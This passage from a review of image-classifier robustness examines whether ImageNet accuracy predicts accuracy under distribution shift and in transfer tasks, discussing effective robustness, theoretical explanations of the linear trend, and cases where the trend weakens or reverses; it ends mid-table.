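Ozbulak and colleagues compared twelve ResNet-50s, each pretrained on ImageNet images without labels by a different self-supervised method and then given a linear probe trained on the labelled images. The models therefore shared an architecture and training images, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged only from 66.5% to 75.1%. ImageNet accuracy still had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

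First-place DINO beat third-place MoCo by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 0.3 on ImageNet-V2, but lost to it by 5.5 points on ImageNet-R (18.9% to 24.4%) and 6.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. These last two gaps are too large to be due to chance, since both test sets have at least 30,000 images. In the published scores for the seven best models, which are all within 2.3 points of each other on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and 0.01 with accuracy on ImageNet-R.

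Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy is not a reliable indicator of performance under distribution shift. That is fair for choosing among these models for use on art or sketches. But twelve models in a narrow range cannot show that the broader trend is absent. The weak correlation on ImageNet-A is little evidence against it, because all twelve models fall below the ResNet-50 bend and score between 1.1% and 3.3% on ImageNet-A.

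### A ratio with the same name

Some recent papers use "effective robustness" for a different quantity. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, divides out-of-distribution accuracy by in-distribution accuracy, which gives the share of a model's accuracy that remains after the shift. This ratio is easy to calculate and needs no trend line, but it tends to favour accurate models. The invented models A and D are both exactly on the line, so both have an effective robustness of zero by Taori and colleagues' definition, but their ratios are 0.77 and 0.87. Model E is 5.9 points below the line, yet its ratio is 0.78, slightly higher than A's.

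The two measures can give opposite results. Ponnock trained small vision transformers to copy another model's attention maps and found that the ratio rose as training got longer, with a correlation of 0.978 across fifteen runs. Effective robustness, measured as distance from a fitted line, fell with longer training. Ponnock reports both results and notes that the definitions differ. The two measures rank models with equal in-distribution accuracy in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when accuracies differ.

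In the largest of the recent comparisons, which covers 326 models, Hesse and colleagues also use a ratio, which they call "OOD robustness". They average it over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. More accurate models had higher ratios. This agrees with the earlier work but does not show that better models beat the trend, since A and D would produce the same result.

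Two of their comparisons are more informative because they involve models of nearly equal accuracy. In the first, transformers had an average ratio of 0.62 and convolutional networks 0.54, although both averaged 81% on ImageNet. This seems to contradict the finding that architecture only moves models along the line, but the groups included models trained on more than ImageNet-1k, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, the average ratio was 0.61 for 16 transformers and 0.60 for 14 convolutional networks. These groups are small and not matched for size, but they give little sign that architecture matters by itself.

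The second comparison is harder to reconcile with the line. It covers three modern training recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which differ mainly in how long training lasts. Models trained with them scored 78% to 80% on ImageNet, against 79% for the same architectures with standard training, but their ratio was about 0.3 instead of 0.52. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the recipes encourage overfitting to the training distribution. The size of the drop should be read with care because the ratio is a geometric mean, which a single very low score can pull down. Ratios of 0.5 on four of the sets and 0.05 on the fifth would give 0.32. On ImageNet-C the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.06 or less, which would mean that models with about 80% accuracy on clean images get only about 5% on damaged ones. A result this extreme should be replicated. If the drop is real, Miller and colleagues may have missed this kind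 of effect because they tested different training settings mainly on photographs, while all five of Hesse and colleagues' sets consist largely of drawings, art or heavily altered images.

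## Why does the straight-line trend appear, and when does it fail?

Better training explains why accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on its shifted versions rise together, but not why very different models fall on nearly the same line. Two theories partly explain the line, but both require conditions that some real shifts do not meet. Under those shifts, models can scatter away from the line, or the trend can reverse, so that models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

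### An artificial task with an almost exact line

Miller and colleagues derive the line for a simple artificial task with two equally common categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each image x is a list of d numbers, equal to its category's mean, yμ, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on each number. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the category from the sign of the weighted sum θ·x.

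For images of category y, this sum has mean y(θ·μ) and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probability that it has the right sign is therefore

accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

The fraction is a signal-to-noise ratio, and it is also the probit of the accuracy. Now suppose that a shift multiplies the category means by α and the noise by γ. Every classifier's ratio changes by the same factor:

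Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

On probit axes, all linear classifiers then fall on one line with slope α/γ, regardless of how their weights were chosen, because the weights affect both accuracies only through the same ratio.

For example, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. If α/γ is 0.8, multiplying by it gives 1.03, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 85%. With the same ratio, a classifier at 99% falls to 96.9%, and one at 70% falls to 66.3%.

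Real shifts do more than weaken the signal or strengthen the noise, so Miller and colleagues also move the mean by a distance β in a random direction Δ. This adds β(θ·Δ)/(γσ‖θ‖) to the OOD probit. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the extra term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With d = 100,000 and β/(γσ) = 0.5, a classifier has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.2 percentage points of the line.

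This argument requires the weights to be independent of Δ, so training must not have given the classifier any information about the shift. The condition fails if an adversary chooses the shift after seeing the classifiers, and it can fail if the models were pretrained on images similar to the shifted ones.

Miller and colleagues offer the task as an illustration, not as a description of real photographs. In their simulations, nearest-neighbour classifiers also followed the line, although the proof does not cover them. But the formula always gives 50% OOD accuracy at 50% ID accuracy, so it cannot produce a shift that halves every model's odds, like the one for the invented models A to D.

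### Noise of a different shape

The derivation also assumes that the shift scales the noise by the same factor in every direction. Suppose some features vary more than others, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The ID probit is then θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ). If the shift adds independent noise with standard deviation s to every feature, the OOD probit is θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²). The ratio of the two probits depends on θ, so the shift reduces the probit by different factors for different classifiers.

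Two hypothetical classifiers each use a single feature. The first uses a strong feature with a mean of ±1 and noise of 0.78, and the second uses a faint one with a mean of ±0.1 and noise of 0.078. Both features have the same signal-to-noise ratio, so both classifiers are right 90% of the time. Adding noise of 0.1 to each feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 89.8% and the second's to 78.5%. If the shift had instead multiplied the existing noise in both features by the same factor, both classifiers would have lost the same amount of accuracy.

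Miller and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10. When they added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel, the R² between ID and OOD accuracy was only 0.44. When they added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, it rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that the noise's covariance matters, but covariance does not fully explain the trend. The R² is still below the 0.99 for artificial fog, and the theory does not predict which corruptions will give a close linear fit.

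### Models that get the same images right

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the line without assuming normal noise or linear classifiers. They start from the overlap in models' errors, particularly that a stronger model is usually right on the images a weaker one gets right. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images. In 76% of the pairs, this share was below 5%.

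To see why this helps, imagine three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, where each model is right on every image that a weaker one gets right. All three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on another 10%. On the shifted data, the middle model stays halfway between the others if the last two groups remain equal in size. If the first group shrinks to 50% and the other two become 12% and 8%, the accuracies are 50%, 62% and 70%, and the middle model is two points above the line through the others. If the last two groups instead become 40% and 0%, the accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line.

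So the shift must also leave the relative sizes of such groups roughly unchanged. Mania and Sra measured this for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 by taking every set of three models and counting the images on which each combination of them was right. After allowing for a difference of less than one percentage point, no group's share of the images rose by more than 38% or fell by more than 31%. For the three models above, a shift of this size can put the middle one at most 5.5 points from the line through the others. If the models' errors were unrelated, the middle one could be more than 16 points from the line.

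This guarantee is much looser than the real fit, where every model is within about one point of the line on probit axes. Mania and Sra therefore explain why the trend is roughly a straight line better than they explain why the fit is so close. They also cast some doubt on whether the probit scale has a deep meaning, since two straight pieces on plain axes fit almost as well (an R² of 0.997, against 0.998 for the probit line). They don't explain why the models are so similar, which could be due to their training data, their architectures or something else.

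### Tissue slides from a new hospital

On Camelyon17, ID accuracy is a poor predictor of OOD accuracy. The task is to decide whether a small patch of breast cancer tissue contains tumour. The OOD patches come from a hospital outside the training data, which stains and photographs its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% in OOD accuracy.

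The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so luck in individual training runs does not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it. Part of the spread may arise because patches from the same slide look alike, so the test set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. When Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracy varied much more.

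Another likely reason is underspecification. Several features may predict the label equally well in the training hospitals, but only some of them may still work in the new one. Models with equally high ID accuracy can then rely on different features because of small differences in training.

### When better models do worse

The trend can also reverse if models use a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand could learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow (Stanford HAI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, 2025).

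The Gaussian model shows how this produces a trade-off. It represents the animal and the background by one number each, with a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. In the shifted pictures the backgrounds are swapped, so cows stand on sand. Three classifiers give the animal a weight of 1 but differ in the weight they give the background.

| Weight on background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, backgrounds swapped | OOD accuracy, backgrounds uninformative |
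|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 76.0% |

The models' ranking reverses even when the background merely stops being informative. The earlier proof does not apply because it relies on the shift being in a random direction, and this shift is along a feature that the classifiers use.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for linear regression and then show such reversals in real data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starts, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer many times, for between one and ten passes through the data each time. Within most of the networks, longer retraining slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

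The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so they also trained classifiers jointly in sets of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered much more of the plot. In some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, which suggests that past some point, further gains on the training hospitals reduce OOD accuracy.

Earlier studies may have missed the inverse correlations because of how they selected and plotted models. Teney and colleagues replotted their ordinary classifiers, keeping only those trained for ten passes and putting all ten networks on one plot. The downward trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022) had reported the same kind of band and no inverse correlations. Researchers can also miss a reversal if they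 keep only the models with the best ID accuracy, because they discard the models with lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations to some extent in four of five other datasets, this time with standard architectures and well-known training methods. One was Waterbirds, a common test of whether models rely on backgrounds. Models often reached their best ID and best OOD accuracy after different passes through the training data, so stopping at the highest ID accuracy would often have missed the version with the best OOD accuracy.

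These results refute the idea that ID accuracy can always stand in for robustness. They are weaker evidence of how common reversals are, which Teney and colleagues admit is hard to estimate. The trade-off can also be avoided. On Camelyon17, other researchers have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments by building in knowledge about the task.

Some relationships change direction partway along the plot. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared accuracy on different parts of the same population and found a moon-shaped curve when the data contained a spurious correlation.

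### Memorising wrong labels

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. Suppose a picture of a cow is labelled "camel". The features that distinguish cows from camels indicate "cow", so a model that fits the label must use something else, such as a detail in one corner of the picture. A model that fits every wrong label will end up with small weights on many features that are irrelevant to the task, which the paper calls nuisance features.

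On ordinary test images, these small weights do little damage because their effects mostly cancel out. If 100 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.02, a mean of zero and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, together they change the classifier's weighted sum by about 0.2 in either direction. That rarely matters if the rest of the sum is 0.6. But if a shift moves each feature by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 1.0 on average, and the classifier will almost certainly get the image wrong. The effect of the shift grows in proportion to the number of nuisance features, while the effect of the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so a model that uses more of these features is more fragile.

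More data of the same quality does not necessarily improve OOD accuracy. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets raised ID accuracy with or without label noise, but they lowered OOD accuracy when there was label noise because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. To add noise, they replaced labels at random with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

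For label noise to reverse the trend, a model must therefore memorise wrong labels, and the shift must act on the features it used to memorise them. The noise rate in the satellite experiment is also much higher than in ImageNet's validation set, where 11% to 16% of labels were wrong according to the two relabellings. Label noise could plausibly explain individual reversals, but nothing here suggests that it has reversed the trend among ImageNet models.

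### Does a straight line mean that the test is too easy?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the straight lines appear because most of these benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that makes spurious features harmful. A more reassuring interpretation is that spurious features cannot be doing much harm if better ID accuracy nearly always brings better OOD accuracy.

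Salaudeen and colleagues argue roughly as follows. Standard training makes a model use any feature that predicts the label, including spurious ones. A test of robustness to spurious features should lower the scores of models that use them. If the models that exploit the training data most fully also get the best OOD scores, then using all those features did not hurt their accuracy on that test. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that the straight-line trend disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still showed the trend.

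Stanford HAI describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in images where many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well in any hospital where images of collapsed lungs also show tubes, but it would fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A benchmark made only of images from more such hospitals could show a perfect straight-line trend without revealing this failure.

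The argument is convincing for benchmarks meant to test for spurious features, but it doesn't make other benchmarks useless. Someone who wants to classify photographs from new camera traps should test on such photographs, whether or not the results form a line. The absence of a line also doesn't prove that a test is good, since adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 breaks the line for a reason other than spurious features.

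A straight-line trend across a whole test set can also hide subsets where the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method to search a test set for images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. In some widely used benchmarks, these made up more than half of the OOD images. Such a search will find a few of these images in almost any test set, because stronger models sometimes fail where weaker ones succeed. The size of the subsets and the recognisable features their images share are therefore stronger evidence than the fact that they exist. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the team also separated these images from those that are simply hard to classify.

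### Why CLIP is on a different line

The models discussed so far were mostly trained or fine-tuned on data from the ID source. Models trained on other data can form a line of their own. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images. It can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet labels, by comparing each picture with descriptions of the categories. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) tested 36 ImageNet-trained models and 39 models that learned from images and text.

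| Test set | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | CLIP with a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.0% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% | 56.2% |
| ObjectNet | 31.6% | 39.8% |

CLIP is 15 points worse on ImageNet but 20 points better on ImageNet-R. Within each of the two groups, ImageNet accuracy still predicts accuracy on most of the shifted sets. When Shi and colleagues pooled all 75 models, ImageNet accuracy had an R² of 0.96 on ImageNet-V2 but only 0.02 on ImageNet-R and 0.08 on ImageNet-Sketch.

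CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in the amount of its training data, the kind of data and the use of captions. The kind of data seems to matter most for robustness. Teney and colleagues cite experiments by Fang and colleagues (2022), who traced CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity. This fits the results on ImageNet-V2, where other models trained on far more data than ImageNet contains gained very little robustness.

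An experiment by Miller and colleagues also suggests that a second line can appear without captions. All ten CIFAR-10 categories can be matched to ImageNet categories, so they tested ordinary ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10. These models lost less accuracy on the CIFAR-10 remake than the usual trend predicts, and formed a separate line above it. CLIP was between the two lines. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models moved to the usual line. Some of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, which favours patterns that work better on its own test set than on the remake. The rest is probably because the remake is harder for current models, since even the models not trained on CIFAR-10 lost some accuracy.

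Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. ImageNet-pretrained models that Miller and colleagues fine-tuned on satellite images fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, but those fine-tuned on camera-trap photographs fell on a different one. They conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may help with new camera positions, whereas the satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. The weight decay used in fine-tuning also affected the camera-trap trend.

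The second line makes effective robustness harder to interpret. ImageNet accuracy is an in-distribution (ID) score for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP. If CLIP does relatively poorly on ImageNet because it wasn't trained on that dataset, the line predicts too low a score for CLIP on other test sets, making it look unusually robust. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed using several ID test sets to compare models with different training data. This makes the comparison fairer but requires more tests of each model.

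Shi, Gare and colleagues instead look at how bad a model's mistakes on ImageNet are. They use WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that a dog and a cat share a closer common ancestor than a cat and a car. For each mistake, they measure how far up the hierarchy one must go from the correct category to reach an ancestor it shares with the wrong answer. The average over a model's mistakes is its LCA distance (for "lowest common ancestor"). The idea is that a model that recognises an ostrich by its long legs and neck may confuse it with a crane, while one that relies on the grass may confuse it with a lion. The legs and neck are more likely than the grass to help a model recognise an ostrich in a drawing.

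Across all 75 models, LCA distance on ImageNet predicted OOD accuracy with an R² of 0.78 on ImageNet-R, 0.82 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.92 on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2 its R² was 0.34, much worse than that of ImageNet accuracy. The high values may overstate how well LCA distance predicts OOD accuracy, because the models form two groups, and any measure that separates the groups will correlate with OOD accuracy when they are pooled.

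Shi and colleagues found some more direct evidence that the hierarchy matters. They trained linear probes on six networks, adding a loss that penalizes confusing distant categories more than confusing close ones. They then averaged each probe's weights with those of an ordinary linear probe. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 6 points for a ResNet-50 and by 1 to 2 points for the other five networks, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

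## Do better ImageNet models do better on different tasks?

In transfer, a model has to learn new categories, whereas the shifted versions of ImageNet keep the original ones. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on a new task if its pictures come from the web, as ImageNet's do. But if people took the pictures for a practical purpose, such as screening eyes for disease, improving ImageNet accuracy beyond about 70% often brings almost no benefit.

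### Twelve datasets from the web

Kornblith and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that better ImageNet models transfer better. Their 12 datasets cover subjects such as food, cars, flowers, textures and scenes. Each has between 2,040 and 75,750 training images and between 10 and 500 categories.

Kornblith et al. retrained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same regularisation settings instead of using published weights. With the published weights, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was low and not statistically significant for linear probes. With the retrained networks, it was 0.99 for linear probes and 0.96 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning outperformed linear probes in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, so 0.96 is the more relevant figure for most users.

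Kornblith and colleagues also set new records on half of the datasets by fine-tuning good ImageNet networks, and beat several methods designed specifically for transfer. One of the datasets, SUN397, consists of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. Inception v4, a network pretrained on ImageNet, did better on it than the best published single model pretrained on Places, a collection of scenes that resembles SUN397 much more closely than ImageNet does.

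### Six datasets collected for a purpose

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* that all 12 datasets come from the web, often from keyword searches on Flickr or Google. Good transfer from ImageNet might therefore depend partly on what web photographs have in common. To test this, they chose six datasets collected to solve practical problems, including four from popular Kaggle competitions.

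They fine-tuned 19 models, from AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet) to a ConvNeXt and several transformers, the best of which scored 83.4%. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and schedule for each one. Across all 19 models, results on every dataset seemed to rise with ImageNet accuracy, but much of that trend came from the weakest models. It nearly vanished on most datasets among models above 70% on ImageNet.

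| Dataset | Categories | Correlation above 70% | Expected gain from 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas (proteins under the microscope) | 28 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Caltech Camera Traps (wild animals) | 15 | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC (melanoma in skin lesions) | 2 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava (leaf diseases) | 5 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| APTOS (eye damage from diabetes) | 5 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
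| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 10 | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The gains are in points on each dataset's own measure, scaled from 0 to 100. For cassava, the measure is accuracy, so a model ten points better on ImageNet should classify about two more leaves correctly in every thousand.

The correlations are less informative than the gains because they are based on few models. AlexNet is below 70%, so at most 18 models are above 70%, too few to statistically distinguish any of these correlations from zero or from a moderately strong correlation. For example, a correlation of 0.26 across 18 models has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.65. The gains show more directly that a better ImageNet score brought little improvement on four of the six datasets and a modest improvement on the camera traps and proteins.

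Averaging over 12 datasets probably explains some of the difference from Kornblith and colleagues' earlier study. The narrow range of ImageNet accuracies does not explain it, since their networks covered an even narrower range.

### Could something else explain the plateau?

A flat line might only mean that a task is easy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, even a mediocre network gets 99% right, so a better one has almost no room to improve. EuroSAT also leaves little room. Every model above 60% on ImageNet scored more than 98.5% on it, and most scored more than 99%.

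Fang and colleagues used the Kaggle competitions to check whether performance on other datasets had also reached a ceiling. Competitors in the eye-disease contest graded the damage from 0 to 4, and the score measured their agreement with clinicians, with larger penalties for larger errors. Fang and colleagues retrained some of their models with bigger images, stronger augmentation and extra data, which improved the submitted models' scores by at least 0.03. A ResNet-50 then scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890, while the winning team's best single network scored 0.927 and its combination of several networks scored 0.936. There was therefore still room for improvement on this dataset, but the gains did not come from a better ImageNet architecture.

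The cassava contest had similar results. The winning team reported 89.5% for an EfficientNet-B4, 89.4% for a MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) and 88.8% for a vision transformer. Their combination of models reached 91.3%.

On the camera-trap images, fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-50 with RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, raised its accuracy from 72.0% to 73.6%. That 1.6-point gain is larger than the 1.1 points the trend line predicts for a model that scores ten points higher on ImageNet.

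Fang and colleagues also considered whether their datasets were too small. Size is an unlikely explanation, because the datasets had between 2,930 and 46,372 training images, well within the range of the 12 web datasets. Parameter count was no better a predictor than ImageNet accuracy. It had seemed promising because two VGG networks, old designs with very many parameters, did better on several datasets than expected from their ImageNet scores.

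They are less convincing about the number of categories. Their datasets have between 2 and 28 categories, and most of the web datasets have more. To test whether this mattered, they ran their own procedure on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, and found a strong correlation with ImageNet accuracy. So a small number of categories does not by itself remove the correlation, and their choice of models or fine-tuning method is unlikely to have produced the plateau. However, the two datasets that gained most from better ImageNet models, the proteins and camera traps, also have the most categories. That could be a coincidence among six datasets, but the CIFAR-10 result alone is not enough to rule out some effect.

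The result also depends on the measure used. The melanoma contest used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a random melanoma higher than a random harmless lesion. When Fang and colleagues used plain accuracy instead, the models' ranking matched their ImageNet ranking more closely.

Noise could also flatten a trend, particularly on the eye images, which had only 732 pictures for evaluation. But noise would affect each dataset separately, and some models did consistently better or worse than expected. Fang and colleagues predicted each model's result on one dataset from its ImageNet accuracy and its average result on the other five. The average added significant information on every dataset except EuroSAT. EfficientNets, for instance, did slightly worse than expected on both the camera traps and the eye images. Performance on these datasets therefore depends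 partly on something they share that ImageNet accuracy does not capture.

### Does it matter where the pictures come from?

Fang and colleagues suspect that the main difference is the source of the pictures. Training a big enough model on enough of the web will eventually cover pictures like those in almost any web dataset, but it isn't guaranteed to cover retinal scans, however large the model. In support, they found that their six datasets were farther from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets were. They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's internal responses to two sets of images.

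Distance from ImageNet does not explain the differences among the six tasks, though. Cassava leaf images are ordinary colour photographs, and better ImageNet models hardly helped with them. The protein images are microscope images of fluorescent cells, which look nothing like ImageNet, yet that task gained most. Fang and colleagues note that ImageNet contains very few plants, which may matter for the leaf results but cannot explain the protein results. They suggest that larger models may help most where a task has a lot of room for improvement.

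The effect of where the pictures come from is also hard to separate from the effect of the task. Grading eye damage means judging how many small lesions a retina has, whereas most ImageNet categories are objects with a characteristic shape. A good test would compare web and clinical pictures of the same condition, using the same categories.

Freiesleben and Zezulka trust ImageNet's rankings more than its absolute accuracies, and argue that the rankings hold across a broad class of image-classification problems. Their main evidence comes from Kornblith and colleagues and from alternative versions of ImageNet, which all consist of web pictures. Their conclusion is well supported for tasks that use such pictures, but results on the six practical datasets suggest that it needs a separate check in fields like medicine.

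### Models with different pretraining data

Users today can choose among models pretrained on billions of captioned web images, on unlabelled photographs, or on collections from their own field. Differences in ImageNet accuracy between these models can reflect their training data as well as how well they learned from it.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 such models on nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images in total. The tasks include identifying plants from pressed specimens, recognising individual beluga whales, and classifying the behaviour of zebras and giraffes filmed from drones. The paper used linear probes, which leave the model fixed, for both the ecology tasks and ImageNet. Most of the ecology tasks again used macro F1 as the score.

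ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average score over the nine tasks (95% interval 20% to 58%). The rank correlation was 0.55 across all 46 models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet, though another passage in the paper gives these figures as 0.82 and 0.55. For models above 75%, the correlation dropped below 0.25 on three individual tasks.

The drop in correlation from 0.55 for all models to 0.42 for strong models is weak evidence that ImageNet has stopped being useful for strong models. The 95% interval for the lower figure is 0.15 to 0.65, which includes 0.55, and a correlation tends to be lower when the models' accuracies span a narrower range. The correlation for all models is more certain, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.64, and it is low for a group that includes both very weak and very strong models.

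Much of the disagreement seems to come from the pretraining data. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of organisms, scored 80.0% on ImageNet and averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks. AIMv2, a general model trained on images and text, scored 86.7% on ImageNet but averaged only 36.9. The effect is clearest on particular tasks, such as identifying fungi. Stevens gives the results of the best model from each of 11 families, and three models trained on organisms took the top three places on that task. As a result, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and fungi scores is only about 0.3, compared with about 0.9 for camera-trap photographs.

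The correlation with ImageNet accuracy is also about 0.9 for mammal behaviour in web videos. The camera-trap photographs did not come from the web, so in this comparison the source of the test pictures matters less than whether some models had specialised training. The 11 models' ImageNet accuracy ranges widely, from 34% to 89%, which helps explain why the correlations are so much higher than among strong models alone.

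Some BioBench tasks also do little to show which model is better, because none of the models can do them. On plankton, the best of the 11 models scored 4.2 out of 100, and random guessing would score 2.1. Fine-tuning would probably raise such scores, and Stevens acknowledges that testing fixed models underestimates what fine-tuning could achieve. *BioBench* is therefore good evidence against choosing among modern models by ImageNet accuracy alone when the task is in ecology and the model will stay fixed. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuned models that all learned from ImageNet.

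In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion from more than 1,500 training runs. A backbone is the pretrained part of a vision system, to which developers add a smaller part for their own task. The tasks included classifying images, finding objects, outlining them, retrieving similar images and coping with distribution shift. To combine the results, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each one was above or below the average model's.

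For most pairs of tasks, the rank correlation between models' results was above 0.8. It was only 0.49 between retrieval and classification, but rose to 0.8 when Goldblum and colleagues left out two types of model that did badly at retrieval. A ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, did best overall.

These correlations are between groups of tasks, so they do not measure how well ImageNet accuracy predicts any particular result. The models also differed greatly in how much data they were pretrained on, and more data probably helped on nearly every task. Among vision transformers, overall performance had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the pretraining dataset, compared with 0.33 among convolutional networks. The classification datasets included satellite images and chest X-rays, but four of the six, including ImageNet, contained everyday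 objects, flowers or aircraft.

The ranking varied more across tasks for three very small networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k. EfficientNet-B0 was the best at classification, retrieval and classification under distribution shift. ResNet-18 was the worst at all three tasks but the best at finding and outlining objects.

*Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) reviews several comparisons of this kind and concludes that rankings depend on the new task, the pretraining data and method, and how users adapt the model. It also warns that fine-tuning every model with the same recipe does not show which architecture is best, because the models' weights were pretrained differently. It therefore treats an architecture and its downloaded weights as a unit.

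### Architectures without pretrained weights

Kornblith and colleagues removed this difficulty by training all 16 of their networks from random weights on each of their 12 datasets.

The correlation with ImageNet accuracy fell from 0.96 with fine-tuning to 0.55. It was 0.86 on the five larger datasets but only 0.29 (not statistically significant) on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images. A few thousand images are probably too few for a large network to reach its full accuracy, and success may then depend more on how easily the network trains. Inception v3 and v4 were among the best on datasets of all sizes.

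Fine-tuning a pretrained model beat training from random weights in 189 of 192 cases. But the benefit was surprisingly small on two datasets, one of cars and one of aircraft. Inception v4 identified cars with 92.7% accuracy when trained from random weights and 93.3% when fine-tuned. For aircraft, the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. ImageNet has few categories as specific as a particular model of car, so pretraining on it may not help much with such fine distinctions. Architectures that did better on ImageNet still did better on both datasets, so an architecture can transfer well even when its pretrained weights add little.

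### 500 random networks

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) asked the same question with many more architectures in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* They drew 500 convolutional networks at random from AnyNetX, the broad family of designs from which Radosavovic and colleagues had derived the RegNets. The networks varied in the depth and width of their four stages, among other things, but all needed between 360 and 400 million operations per image. The researchers trained each one from random weights on ImageNet, on eight other datasets, and on versions of ImageNet cut to 100, 10, 5 or 2 categories.

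The table gives the rank correlation between a network's error on each dataset and its error on ImageNet. The last column uses the version of ImageNet whose number of categories is closest to that of the dataset.

| Dataset | Categories | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with the closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
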